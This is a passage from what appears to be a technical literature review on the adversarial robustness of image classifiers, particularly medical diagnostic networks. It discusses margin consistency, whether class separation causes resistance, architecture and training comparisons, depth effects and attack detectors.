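Both exceptions came from methods that directly target input margins. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, choose a separate attack budget for each training image to push the boundary away from it. DyART prioritizes enlarging the smallest input margins, according to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025). Such training might change the input margins without a matching change in the logit margins. But Ngnawé and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 in another MMA network, which they tested with input changes measured by Euclidean length, so MMA training doesn't always destroy consistency.

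Good robust accuracy does not guarantee consistency. The DyART network had the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks, 63.9%, while the network with standard adversarial training had the lowest, 36.9%.

For the two exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict the input margin from the representation. They estimated the margins of 5,000 training images by attacking them, and held back 1,000 of these images for validation. The table shows that the learned score ranked images much better than the logit margin did, so the hidden layers contained information about vulnerability that the logit margin did not capture. However, extracting this information required thousands of attacks, and the learned score for the MMA network still flagged half of the resistant images.

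### Why a limit on sensitivity is not enough

A low Lipschitz constant L does not guarantee consistency, because an image's true input margin can exceed its lower bound, m/L, by a factor that varies from image to image.

Suppose that no logit margin can change by more than 1 per grey level. Image P, with a logit margin of 1, then has an input margin of at least 1 grey level, and Q, with a logit margin of 2, has one of at least 2. Their actual input margins of 6 and 3 satisfy these limits, but P has the larger input margin despite its smaller logit margin. This is because P's logit margin falls by an average of only 1/6 per grey level on the way to the boundary, while Q's falls by 2/3. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) accordingly ties the budget that an image can withstand to both its own margin and the sensitivity around it.

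Consistency requires a network's sensitivity to be similar across images, but it need not be low. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that consistency arises when a network stretches distances by roughly the same factor around every image, at least in the direction of the decision boundary. In support of this, they found that images with larger input margins also had representations further from those of their closest adversarial examples, and that this distance correlated with the logit margin.

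Under perfect neural collapse, the extreme case of class separation, every image of a class would have the same representation and therefore the same feature margin, so feature margins could not rank images within that class. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that collapse is never complete in practice, and argue that the small remaining differences contain the information about input margins.

### When the ranking can be used

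The network must first be resistant enough that an attack at the chosen budget can't change every diagnosis, or there are no resistant images to pick out. Adversarial training usually solves this but lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat. At very small budgets, an undefended network may also have both resistant and vulnerable images, as the kidney ViT did. Ngnawé and colleagues tested only networks with robust training, so their results don't show whether logit margins would distinguish the two in an undefended network.

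A ranking within one network also can't be used to compare two networks. Logit margins, like raw distances between representations, have an arbitrary scale. The thresholds that caught 95% of vulnerable images at 8 grey levels ranged from 1.20 to 11.04 across the CIFAR-10 networks, so an image with a logit margin of 3 would count as resistant in one network and vulnerable in another. Two networks could have perfect margin consistency and identical logit margins while one had input margins twice as large. Margin consistency therefore can't explain why the kidney ViT resisted attack better than ResNet50.

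Checking whether hidden features predict vulnerability requires a strong attack. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained networks on ordinary photographs, increasing the number of PGD steps from 10 to 200 while keeping the maximum allowed change fixed. One ViT kept 60.1% of its initially correct predictions after 10 steps but only 8.4% after 200. Across all the networks, the share that survived 10 steps had almost no rank correlation (−0.006) with the further drop under the longer attack.

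Huang and colleagues found that a better warning sign is how much further PGD lowers the logit margin than a single step does. They divide this difference by the fall that the gradient predicts, and call the result drift. For example, if the gradient predicts a fall of 2, one step achieves 1.5 and ten steps achieve 2.4, the drift is (2.4 − 1.5)/2 = 0.45. An image that started with a margin of 3 would survive this attack with a margin of 0.6. Networks with higher typical drift lost more to the longer attack, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

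The same quantities also helped predict which individual images were vulnerable. Of 21,636 predictions that survived 10 attack steps, 7,896 failed by step 200. When a prediction that later failed was paired with one that held, drift minus the remaining margin was higher for the one that failed in 82% of pairs. This method works without adversarial training, but it requires a short attack on every image, so it lacks the main practical advantage of margin consistency.

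Finally, the ranking applies to unaltered images. FAB stops just across the boundary, so its adversarial examples have tiny logit margins and a threshold on the margin would flag them. An attacker who expects such a check can push the image further into the wrong class. For example, the matching attack of Shams and colleagues moves an image's representation close to that of an ordinary image with another diagnosis, and that ordinary image may have a large margin. Ngnawé and colleagues leave attacks designed to evade their score to future work.

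### Evidence from medical images

No published study appears to have tested margin consistency against input margins on medical images. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It classifies 143 slides of lung cancer by subtype and reports Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, which it presents as support for the robustness of its method. But these correlations compare feature margins with logit margins, both of which come from the final layer. They indicate how far the class weights are from being equally spaced, not how easily an attacker could change a diagnosis. The study reports no adversarial attacks or estimates of input margins.

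Related medical work examines robustness to factors other than adversarial attacks. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) covers natural corruptions, and *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) computes margins for confounders, such as the hospital an image came from. The tools for a proper test of this view already exist, since Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues ran FAB on kidney tiles and also trained kidney classifiers adversarially.

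### The check a hospital would need to run

A hospital could adapt the procedure that Ngnawé and colleagues used to estimate robust accuracy from a small sample. They attacked 500 random images, chose a threshold and applied it to the logit margins of the full test set. The estimates were accurate for the consistent networks but not for the two exceptions. For a diagnostic classifier, the check would have these steps:

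1. Fix the model, the image processing and the budget in grey levels. Confirm that some images are vulnerable at that budget and others resistant.
2. Draw a random sample of the hospital's own images that played no part in training, with enough patients for each diagnosis.
3. Estimate each input margin with a minimum-distance attack. Add steps and random starting points until the margins stop shrinking, and compare the results with a different attack.
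4. Calculate τ between the input margins and the logit margins, for all images together and for each diagnosis. In a weakly consistent network, Ngnawé and colleagues found that the correlation varied considerably between classes.
5. Choose a threshold on half of the patients, then count the missed vulnerable images and the flagged resistant ones in the other half.

If the second half contained 100 vulnerable images from different patients, a threshold that catches 95% of vulnerable images overall could easily appear to catch from 91% to 99%. For a rare diagnosis with ten vulnerable images, the result would mean very little. Adding more tiles from the same slide wouldn't solve this problem, because they are not independent. The margin also has to be measured for the same decision that the attack targets. When a system averages its scores over a slide, as the kidney classifiers did, the margin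 of a single tile doesn't show how easily an attacker could change the patient's diagnosis.

A flag would mean that a small change to the image could alter the diagnosis, which may still be correct. Vulnerability and error are related, since *RAT* (2025) found that misclassified images tend to have smaller input margins than correctly classified ones. But a network can also misclassify an image far from any decision boundary, and this check would not flag that image. The hospital would have to repeat the check after retraining the model, because the new weights could change both the ranking and the threshold.

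## Does separation cause resistance? Comparing architectures and training for separation

In the kidney study by Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, the ViT separated the cancer subtypes better than ResNet50 and was more resistant to attack. The better separation may have caused the greater resistance, or the ViT's architecture, pretraining or training method may have caused both.

If the architecture causes the resistance, ViTs should also be harder to attack in other medical comparisons. If separation causes it, training a network of any architecture to keep its classes further apart should make it harder to attack.

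### Later comparisons on medical images

In later studies, the ViT has not consistently resisted attack better than CNNs. In *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025), Sadik, Rahman and colleagues trained a ViT and two CNNs to recognise five skin conditions, including eczema and melanoma, and tested them on images altered with PGD.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under PGD after adversarial training |
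|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 94.4% | 27.6% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.2% | 70.0% | 81.6% |
| VGG16 | 84.0% | 54.4% | 82.6% |

As in the kidney study, the ViT and ResNet-50 were about equally accurate on clean images. But this time the attack lowered the ViT's accuracy by 67 percentage points and ResNet-50's by only 24. Sadik and colleagues attribute this to the ViT's global attention, which they think makes it sensitive to small changes spread across the image. They didn't test this explanation, and the kidney ViT also used global attention.

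The comparison may not have been fair. One aim of the study was to test whether attacks built on the ViT transferred to CNNs, and it is unclear from the paper whether the CNNs were tested on these transferred images or on attacks built on the CNNs themselves. If the images were transferred, the ViT faced a white-box attack and the CNNs faced a black-box one, which is easier to resist. ResNet-50's 70% accuracy would be high for an undefended network under direct attack, since the white-box PGD attacks of Finlayson and colleagues reduced accuracy on skin images to 0%.

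The paper doesn't state the perturbation budget either. After adversarial training, VGG16 scored almost as well on attacked images as it originally had on clean ones. Adversarial training usually leaves a wide gap, so the budget may have been small, or the test may have reused images made to fool the networks before that training.

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison, testing seven attacks on four CNNs and three transformers with images of tissue, skin lesions, retinas and chests. They built attacks on one network and tried them on every network in the same family. Attacks transferred between transformers succeeded 91.1% to 93.4% of the time, compared with 72% to 82.4% between CNNs. Direct attacks also succeeded more often against the transformers, averaging at least 99.5% at every budget, compared with 93.1% to 94.1% for the CNNs.

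However, these networks had learned to recognise everyday objects, and Curl and colleagues did not train them further on medical images, so the networks could not diagnose anything. The study defined attack success as the share of images that a network misclassified after the attack. A network that has never learned the diagnoses would misclassify most images even without an attack, and the paper does not report accuracy on unattacked images.

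Several of the results suggest that ordinary errors account for much of the reported success:

- A 16-fold increase in the budget made little difference. Transferred attacks on CNNs succeeded between 75.5% and 79.0% of the time at every budget.
- When transferred, single-step FGSM did about as well as much stronger attacks. All six attacks built on a single network had success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%.
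- The network under attack mattered far more than the one used to build the attack. ResNet-50 misclassified 72.0% to 73.5% of images whichever other CNN the attack came from, and Inception-v3 misclassified 81.2% to 82.4%.

The attacks had some effect, since direct attacks succeeded more often than transferred ones. But attacks may transfer at high rates between the transformers only because these networks are alike. Two of the three, ViT-B/16 and DeiT, have nearly the same architecture, while the four CNNs have quite different designs. Curl and colleagues also did not test attacks from one family on the other.

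The malaria study by Hasan and colleagues found no difference between architectures under a strong direct attack. PGD reduced their main model, a Swin transformer with attention limited to local windows, to 0% accuracy, and did the same to a small CNN (MobileNetV3) and a small ViT. Because all three fell to 0%, the result can't show which would have withstood a slightly smaller attack budget. Their accuracy did differ under single-step FGSM, but the comparison is misleading because the Swin transformer's 68% depended on its rounded weights. With its original weights it kept only 15%, while the small ViT fell to about 61% with either rounded or original weights.

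The table shows how the four studies differ. Curl and colleagues rescaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1, twice the usual range. If they applied their attack budgets after rescaling, those budgets would be half as large in grey levels as the same values on the usual range.

| Study | Images | Attack | Budget in grey levels | ViTs compared with CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues | Kidney and stomach cancer | Direct, several methods | 0.06 to 0.38 in the main comparison | More resistant |
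| Sadik and colleagues | Skin conditions | PGD, direct on the ViT and possibly transferred to the CNNs | Not stated | Less resistant |
| Curl and colleagues | Tissue, skin, retina, chest | Seven methods, direct and transferred within each family | 2 to 32, or 1 to 16 | Less resistant, but without medical training |
| Hasan and colleagues | Malaria blood cells | Direct, 20-step PGD | 7.7 | Equal, at 0% accuracy |

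The difference in attack budget alone could explain why the kidney and malaria results differ. The malaria budget was about 20 times the largest in the main kidney comparison, and the kidney ViT's advantage had almost disappeared at ε = 0.1. The skin result could be due to the use of transferred attacks on the CNNs, and Curl and colleagues' result could be due to the lack of training on medical images. None of the three later studies measured class separation, so even if one architecture had clearly been more resistant, they could not have shown whether separation was the reason.

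### The training recipe as a common cause

Networks with different architectures usually also have different training recipes, which include the optimiser, the number of passes through the data, and how the developer alters training images to add variety. *Hands-on Evaluation of Visual Transformers for Object Recognition and Detection* (Vlachogiannis and Koutsomitropoulos, 2025) summarises a 2021 study by Bai and colleagues that compared a small transformer with a ResNet-50, a CNN of similar size and accuracy on ordinary photographs. The transformer's advantage in robustness shrank when the CNN's training used similar techniques. When recipes differ, some of the apparent effect of architecture may therefore come from the recipe.

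A training recipe can affect both separation and resistance. For example, a common technique called MixUp trains a network on blends of two images with blended labels, so a blend of 70% benign and 30% malignant has the label "0.7 benign, 0.3 malignant". The network learns to change its output gradually between the classes, which may make it less sensitive to small changes in an image. MixUp may also rearrange the groups in the hidden layer. If only the ViT's recipe included MixUp, the ViT could differ from the CNN in separation and resistance without either difference causing the other.

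Pretraining raises the same problem. In Vlachogiannis and Koutsomitropoulos's own comparison, the ViTs were pretrained on a larger set of photographs than most of the other networks. The kidney study included an additional CNN, BiT, which makes size and pretraining less likely explanations there, but one more network can't rule out every difference in how the networks were trained.

Architecture may still affect resistance by changing how sensitive a model is to small changes in the image. Vlachogiannis and Koutsomitropoulos also describe a study by Benz and colleagues, who found that direct attacks needed larger changes to fool ViTs than CNNs. The ViTs relied more on broad, smooth patterns and the CNNs more on fine detail, which is more vulnerable to attack. This explanation matches the inference Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues drew from their gradients, and it doesn't require the ViT's classes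 to be further apart.

### Losses that push classes apart

Architectures differ in many ways at once, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of separation. A developer can come closer to isolating it by keeping the architecture and data the same and adding a term to the training loss that pushes the classes apart.

Most of these losses use a prototype for each class, a point in the hidden layer around which that class's images should gather. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, started from the separation view. They considered the closeness of the classes in the hidden layers to be the main reason that small changes can fool a network. For an image with representation h and true class y, they added this term to the usual loss:

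‖h − c_y‖ − average over other classes j of ( ‖h − c_j‖ + ‖c_y − c_j‖ ).

Here c_y is the prototype of the true class and c_j is the prototype of another class. Minimising the term pulls the image towards its own prototype, pushes it away from the others and pushes the prototypes apart. The network learns the positions of the prototypes during training.

In the one-dimensional example, let the benign prototype be at 0 and the malignant one at 4. A malignant image at 3.5 contributes 0.5 − (3.5 + 4) = −7. Moving it to 4 lowers this to −8. Then multiplying every representation and prototype by 10 lowers it to −80 without widening the gaps relative to the spread. A network can therefore lower the formula's value by enlarging its features, which adds no resistance.

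Mustafa and colleagues also give a condition that would guarantee resistance. Suppose an attack can move any representation by at most λ. If representations of images from different classes are always more than 2λ apart, attacks cannot move them to the same point, so a boundary can still separate the classes. This is correct, but their loss does not limit λ, which measures sensitivity.

Their experiments nevertheless seemed to show a large benefit. They trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with ten steps of PGD at ε = 0.03. Accuracy under attack was 0.01% with the ordinary loss, 13.6% with the separation term in the last hidden layer and 27.2% with it in three layers. Clean accuracy stayed at about 90%. *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) accordingly says the separation term is not enough to improve robustness without similar constraints on other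 hidden layers. Combining the three-layer version with adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 46.7%.

Mustafa and colleagues checked for gradient masking and found none of the usual signs. PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM, direct attacks lowered it more than transferred ones, and accuracy fell to zero as the attack budget grew. An attack that targeted the separation term as well as the ordinary loss lowered accuracy by only another 0.1 percentage points.

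The resistance almost disappeared under a stronger test. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack and used it on 49 defended networks without random components. They list the separation network's reported accuracy under attack as 32.32% at 8 grey levels, which AutoAttack reduced to 0.28%, or 28 of the 10,000 test images. The accuracy of a network with standard adversarial training fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

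This is the strongest evidence against the idea that widening the gaps between classes is enough to produce resistance. However, it isn't certain whether the tested network's training included attacked images, because its clean accuracy of 89.16% matches neither main version in the 2019 paper. If it did, the result would be even stronger evidence against this idea.

Separation can also make a weak network look robust, because the usual loss has almost no gradient when predictions are very confident. Croce and Hein showed on another defended network that this can make PGD ineffective, and that dividing the scores by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. A loss that rewards larger features could also make PGD ineffective in this way, but Croce and Hein did not establish that this happened in the network of Mustafa and colleagues.

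The same concern applies to *Beyond cross-entropy* (Ali, Migliorati and colleagues, 2020), which fixed the positions of the classes in advance. It trained each class to follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred 70 units along its own axis. Any two centres are then about 99 units apart, which gives a Fisher ratio of 4,900. It left out adversarial training because that takes a lot of computation and tends to protect against one specific type of attack.

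Under five steps of PGD, the networks trained for separation kept more accuracy than networks trained with the ordinary loss. They also did better than networks trained with three methods that limit sensitivity, which at face value supports the view that separation causes resistance. In a targeted attack on handwritten digits, the classes moved into one another's places in an undefended network but stayed where they were in the network trained for separation.

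But on colour photographs the budgets reached only about 1.5 grey levels, and five steps of PGD is a much weaker test than AutoAttack. With scores 70 apart, the softmax probability of the true class differs from 1 by only about 10⁻³⁰, so if the attack used the ordinary loss, it had almost no gradient to follow. A test with AutoAttack would show whether the resistance is real.

### Adding separation to adversarial training

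Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues combined prototypes with adversarial training in a method called Adv-DPNP. They think earlier prototype methods did less well partly because attacked images could shift the prototypes, and because the prototypes were separate from the final classifier's weights. In Adv-DPNP, the prototypes are also the classifier's weights, and only clean images can shift them. Attacked images train the earlier layers to bring such images back to the prototypes.

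The loss for each image, clean or attacked, is

cross-entropy + (λ/2) · ‖h − c_y‖²,

where cross-entropy is the usual classification loss and λ sets the strength of the pull towards the prototype. A second term pushes each prototype away from its nearest rival, most strongly when the two are close. A third penalises differences between the output probabilities for clean and attacked versions of an image, as TRADES does. The prototypes must stay on a sphere of fixed radius, so the network can't push them apart simply by enlarging them.

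The table compares ResNet-18 networks trained with six methods. AT-HE and MART have not come up before. AT-HE compares features and weights by their angle alone, and MART emphasises misclassified images. The separation ratio is the version of the Fisher ratio in which lower is better. The attacks had a budget of 8 grey levels. The ratios use PGD, and the accuracy figures use AutoAttack.

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: accuracy under attack | CIFAR-10: ratio, clean / attacked | CIFAR-100: accuracy under attack | CIFAR-100: ratio, clean / attacked |
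|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.39% | 0.00% | 0.029 / 0.597 | 0.00% | 0.011 / 0.114 |
| Standard adversarial | 83.78% | 48.20% | 0.082 / 0.161 | 24.98% | 0.023 / 0.041 |
| AT-HE | 80.28% | 47.29% | 0.139 / 0.271 | 25.73% | 0.023 / 0.043 |
| TRADES | 81.38% | 49.00% | 0.156 / 0.254 | 25.06% | 0.032 / 0.049 |
| MART | 79.60% | 48.18% | 0.099 / 0.189 | 25.61% | 0.024 / 0.038 |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% | 49.18% | 0.059 / 0.084 | 25.39% | 0.019 / 0.029 |

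Among the five networks that trained on attacked images, Adv-DPNP had by far the best separation, but its accuracy under attack was hardly different from the others'. On CIFAR-10, the ratio for attacked images varied more than threefold between networks, while accuracy under attack varied by less than two percentage points. On CIFAR-100, Adv-DPNP separated the classes best but came third in accuracy under attack. The rank correlation between better separation and higher accuracy, both measured under attack, is 0.7 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on CIFAR-100, but neither figure is reliable with only five networks.

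The angles between class centres also suggest that greater separation adds little resistance. On CIFAR-10, the two closest centres were 65° apart with standard adversarial training and 94.5° apart with Adv-DPNP, close to the maximum of about 96° for ten equally spaced classes. Yet accuracy under attack was only one percentage point higher with Adv-DPNP. The gain was no larger against weaker attacks, at about half a point for both 2 and 4 grey levels.

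Even the one-point gain may not come from separation. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues report no ablation experiments, which remove one part of a method at a time to measure its effect. TRADES, which has a similar consistency term but no prototypes, had accuracy under attack within 0.2 points of Adv-DPNP's. The researchers did check that PGD wasn't stopping too early. Increasing the attack from 20 to 500 steps lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one point, and attacking the full training loss made almost no difference.

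Adv-DPNP's advantage is clearer on clean images, where it was 0.85 points more accurate than standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and 3.25 points more accurate than TRADES. *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness* also credits the method of Mustafa and colleagues, when combined with adversarial training, with a smaller loss of clean accuracy. Separation terms may therefore be more useful for preserving clean accuracy than for adding resistance.

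### Discrete representations of prostate scans

In *Robust prostate disease classification using transformers with discrete representations*, Santhirasekaram, Winkler and colleagues (2024) tried to make a network's hidden layers more stable instead of spreading the classes apart. The network classifies prostate lesions on MRI scans as low, medium or high risk. It first learns a codebook of 128 vectors, then replaces the vector for each small region of the scan with the nearest one in the codebook. A transformer makes the diagnosis from the replacements.

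Replacing each value with the nearest codebook entry removes small disturbances. Suppose two neighbouring entries are 0 and 1. A value of 0.3 becomes 0, and it still becomes 0 if noise raises it to 0.45. It becomes 1 only if noise raises it past 0.5.

The method reduced the effect of random noise on three-class diagnosis. Gaussian noise lowered the new model's AUROC by an average of just over one percentage point across the risk groups, compared with 5.0 points for a ResNet-50 and 4.5 for an ordinary ViT. Motion blur lowered it by 3.8 points, compared with 5.2 for the ResNet-50. The new model also did slightly better when the training and test scans came from scanners of different magnetic strengths. But the noise and blur tests used only 30 lesions, and the standard deviations of the AUROCs were between 0.05 and 0.12, so these differences are uncertain.

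Santhirasekaram and colleagues did not attack the model or measure class separation. The new model also differed from the others in its encoder and its way of combining two types of scan, as well as in its codebook. The experiment therefore can't show how much the codebook contributed, or whether separation contributed at all.

The codebook may also fail to stop an attacker. A change of just over 0.01 is enough to switch the output for a value of 0.49 from 0 to 1, so the codebook removes some small changes and greatly enlarges others. Random noise rarely pushes many regions over such thresholds in a harmful direction, but an attack is designed to. The gradient of the codebook step is zero almost everywhere, because most tiny changes don't alter its output, so a simple gradient attack could fail even if the model isn't robust. Rounding produced the same kind of false resistance in the malaria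 transformer.

### How to test causation

A developer can change some separation scores without changing any prediction, so a higher silhouette alone can't make a network resistant. In the earlier example with one diagnostic feature and 767 features of random noise, the silhouette is about 0.005. The developer could divide each noise feature by 1,000 and multiply its weights in the final classifier by 1,000. Every image, clean or attacked, would get the same diagnosis as before, but the silhouette would rise to nearly 0.7. NC1 would stay at 0.125.

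Training for wider separation may still change how the network responds to pixels. To test this on the kidney images, researchers could train a ResNet and a ViT of similar size with the same pretraining and recipe. They would train each architecture with and without a separation loss, and with and without adversarial training. Using five random seeds for each of these eight combinations would give 40 networks. The networks trained without adversarial training matter most, because they would show what separation can do on its own.

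Before attacking the networks, researchers would have to confirm that the separation loss had widened the gaps between classes on new patients' images, using a measure that doesn't depend on the scale of the features. They would also need to compare networks with similar clean accuracy. They could then estimate each image's input margin and measure how far attacks move its representation, using perturbations from below one grey level up to eight. Running both AutoAttack and an attack designed for the separation loss would guard against mistaking a weak attack for a resistant network.

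The two explanations predict different results. If the separation loss doubles the typical distance to the boundary and attacks move representations no further than before, images should withstand about twice the budget, and separation has caused resistance. If attacks also move representations twice as far, images should withstand only about the same budget as before, and the wider gap has not made them more resistant.

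The researchers should also try the reverse by penalising movement under small input changes without any term that pushes the classes apart. If this increased the input margins while separation on clean images stayed the same, sensitivity would be the better explanation. Finally, they could adjust the strength of the separation loss until the ResNet separated the kidney subtypes as well as the ViT. If separation explains the ViT's advantage, attacks on the two networks should need about the same budget.

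## Do early layers resist attack, or are they not its target?

Most of the separation scores discussed so far come from the penultimate layer, next to the output that an attack tries to change. The representations in the first few layers, however, often still indicate the correct class even when an attack makes the network misclassify every image.

Early layers may be hard to disturb, in which case a developer could make a diagnostic tool more robust by relying on them. Or they may be as vulnerable as the rest of the network and look robust only because the usual attacks are designed to change the final scores. Such an attack isn't optimized to change an early layer any more than changing the output requires.

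### Early layers after a successful attack

Su and colleagues measured class structure at several depths in the two CNNs they used to study neural collapse. At each layer, they computed class centres from clean training images and assigned each attacked image to the nearest centre. On attacked CIFAR-10 images that reduced the full networks' accuracy to 0%, this method was still about 40% accurate in early layers, compared with 10% for guessing. Results were similar for training and test images.

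NC1, the ratio of noise to signal, followed the same pattern. On clean images it fell steadily with depth, so early layers separated the classes less well than late ones. In early layers it was about the same for attacked and clean images, and the two diverged only in later layers.

The early layers of the undefended networks even scored higher under attack than the same layers in adversarially trained networks. Su and colleagues warn that these scores are not directly comparable, because each network was tested on images altered specifically to fool it. A fragile network may be fooled by changes that barely affect its early layers, while fooling a robust one may take changes that disturb every layer. They leave open whether the tighter grouping in early layers protects the classifiers or the early representations are simply more stable.

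The attack's target could explain the result without either kind of protection. PGD moves each pixel in the direction that raises the loss at the output. A classifier that reads an early layer has a different gradient, and if the two gradients are unrelated, the attack affects it much as random noise would. For a linear unit that reads the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, this would make the attack about √3,072, or 55, times weaker than one aimed at that unit. Real gradients at different depths are probably related to some extent, but an early layer could be very sensitive and still survive an attack aimed at the output.

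### How the effect grows with depth

In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025), Islam, Chacko and colleagues followed an attack through the 12 layers of a ViT. They altered 500 ordinary photographs so that the final class token of each would match that of a randomly chosen target image, much as Shams and colleagues did with medical images. They compared the class tokens of the original and altered photographs in every layer. These tokens stayed very similar in the first three layers, drifted apart over the next six and diverged sharply in the last three, where the tokens of the altered photographs came to resemble those of their targets. Patch tokens showed a similar pattern.

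An attack may have changed the early layers even if similarity there is high. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.98 are a fifth of their length apart. Later layers can also enlarge a small difference. Suppose that each of 12 layers increases the disturbance by 50%, relative to the distance between classes. The disturbance grows 3.4-fold over the first three layers and 130-fold over all 12, so after three layers it is less than 3% of its final size.

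A damping experiment by Islam and colleagues supports this account. They identified the units in each layer that mattered most for altered images but not for the originals, and cut those units' activity to a tenth. Damping the first layer alone restored most of the lost accuracy, while damping only the last layers left accuracy near zero. The damage therefore began in the first layer, although the similarity scores barely showed it there. In the main test, damping raised the ViT's accuracy on altered images from 0% to 71.6% and lowered its clean accuracy from 88.0% to 85.7%. The paper reports no attack designed to account for the damping, so the restored accuracy is weak evidence of a working defence.

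Amplification also occurs without an attack. *Later Is Better* (2026) studied token reduction, which saves computation by giving a ViT fewer patch tokens to process. The disturbance this causes grew most when it began in the early layers. Corrupting the images made early disturbances grow even more but hardly affected the growth of late ones.

The medical evidence on depth is less direct. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, examined a CNN that detects melanoma in skin photographs. Four steps of PGD at 4 grey levels lowered its accuracy from 87.5% to 0%. They also used t-SNE to plot the representations at three depths after a stronger attack of 60 steps at 10 grey levels. In deeper layers, clean test images were closer to the training images of their own class, while attacked images were closer to the opposite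 class. This looks like the growth that Islam and colleagues measured, and it ends with the attacked images grouped with the wrong class. But t-SNE doesn't preserve distances, so the plots can't show how fast the effect grew.

Xu and colleagues also compared ResNets of different depths on the melanoma images. Accuracy under the four-step attack was 36.2% with 50 layers, 25.3% with 101 and 15.3% with 152, while clean accuracy rose slightly, from 83.6% to 85.5%. They conclude that developers of diagnostic tools should be wary of adding layers. One would expect this trend if each layer amplifies the disturbance, but the deeper networks also had more weights, and a longer attack might have reduced all three accuracies to zero.

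A large displacement in a layer doesn't always matter to the output. *PASA-KV* (2026) attacked a model that controls a robot and measured how far the attack moved attention's key and value vectors in each of 30 layers. Across layers, displacement correlated with the strength of the attack at only 0.32 for keys and 0.53 for values. A layer's representation can move far in directions that the rest of the model hardly uses, while a small move in a direction that determines the output can change the result.

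### Medical attacks leave traces in deep layers

If disturbances grow with depth, attacked images should be easiest to recognise in the deep layers. Ma and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 on three two-class tasks: diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lung in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin images.

PGD changed each pixel by at most one grey level (ε = 1/255), yet it lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 0% on retinal images, from 94.0% to 0% on X-rays and from 87.6% to 0.4% on skin images. The limit was only half a grey level if ε was applied after rescaling the pixels to run from −1 to 1. The paper cites budgets of more than 8 grey levels for ordinary photographs, but those are for targeted attacks, which are harder, so the comparison exaggerates how much more fragile the medical networks are.

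Ma and colleagues attribute the fragility mainly to the use of very large networks for fairly simple tasks, and partly to the rich texture of medical images. They found that the loss rose much more steeply around medical images than around ordinary photographs, which points to high sensitivity to small changes in the image. Weak separation may also have contributed. The chest X-ray model had an AUROC of only 0.61 before any attack, so it ranked diseased images above healthy ones only slightly better than chance, and its 94% accuracy probably reflects a large majority of healthy images.

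They then trained detectors to tell attacked images from clean ones. One used **kernel density**, which measures how closely an image's representation is surrounded by those of training images from the class that the network has assigned to it:

KD(x) = average over those training images x′ of exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖² / σ²).

The constant σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. If σ is 1, a training image at distance 0.5 contributes 0.78 and one at distance 3 contributes about 0.0001. An image far from every typical member of its assigned class therefore has a density near zero, which suggests something is wrong with it.

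Another detector used **local intrinsic dimensionality** (LID), which depends on how the distances to an image's n nearest neighbours are spread:

LID(x) = −1 / [ average over i of log(rᵢ / rₙ) ].

Here rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour and rₙ is the distance to the furthest of the n. If four neighbours lie at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the LID is 1.7. If they lie at 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4.0, it is about 26. The second pattern is typical of a point outside the region that ordinary images occupy, since all its neighbours are about equally far away. Ma and colleagues computed one LID value for every layer and gave the full list to the detector. A third detector used the representation from the layer before the output.

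The table gives each detector's AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones. The ranges cover four attacks.

| Images | Kernel density | LID | Deep representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 1.000 | 0.942 to 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.993 to 1.000 | 0.784 to 0.969 | 1.000 |
| Skin | 1.000 | 0.648 to 0.959 | 0.987 to 0.998 |

The paper's headline figure of more than 0.98 therefore holds for kernel density and the deep representation but not for LID, which did worst against single-step FGSM. The skin test set also had only 107 images, and the researchers then removed those the network had misclassified. According to Ma and colleagues, such detectors often score below 0.80 against some of these attacks on ordinary photographs. They suggest that medical images normally activate only a small part of a deep layer, so the widespread activity an attack causes stands out.

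These detectors measure the separation between attacked and clean images, not between diagnoses. Attacked and clean images can be nearly perfectly separated while every diagnosis is wrong, as happened here. The separation also depends on the attacker's aim, and these attacks only had to change the diagnosis, with no penalty for unusual representations. *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2020) showed that detectors of this kind largely fail against an attacker who takes them into account.

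### Letting early layers vote on the diagnosis

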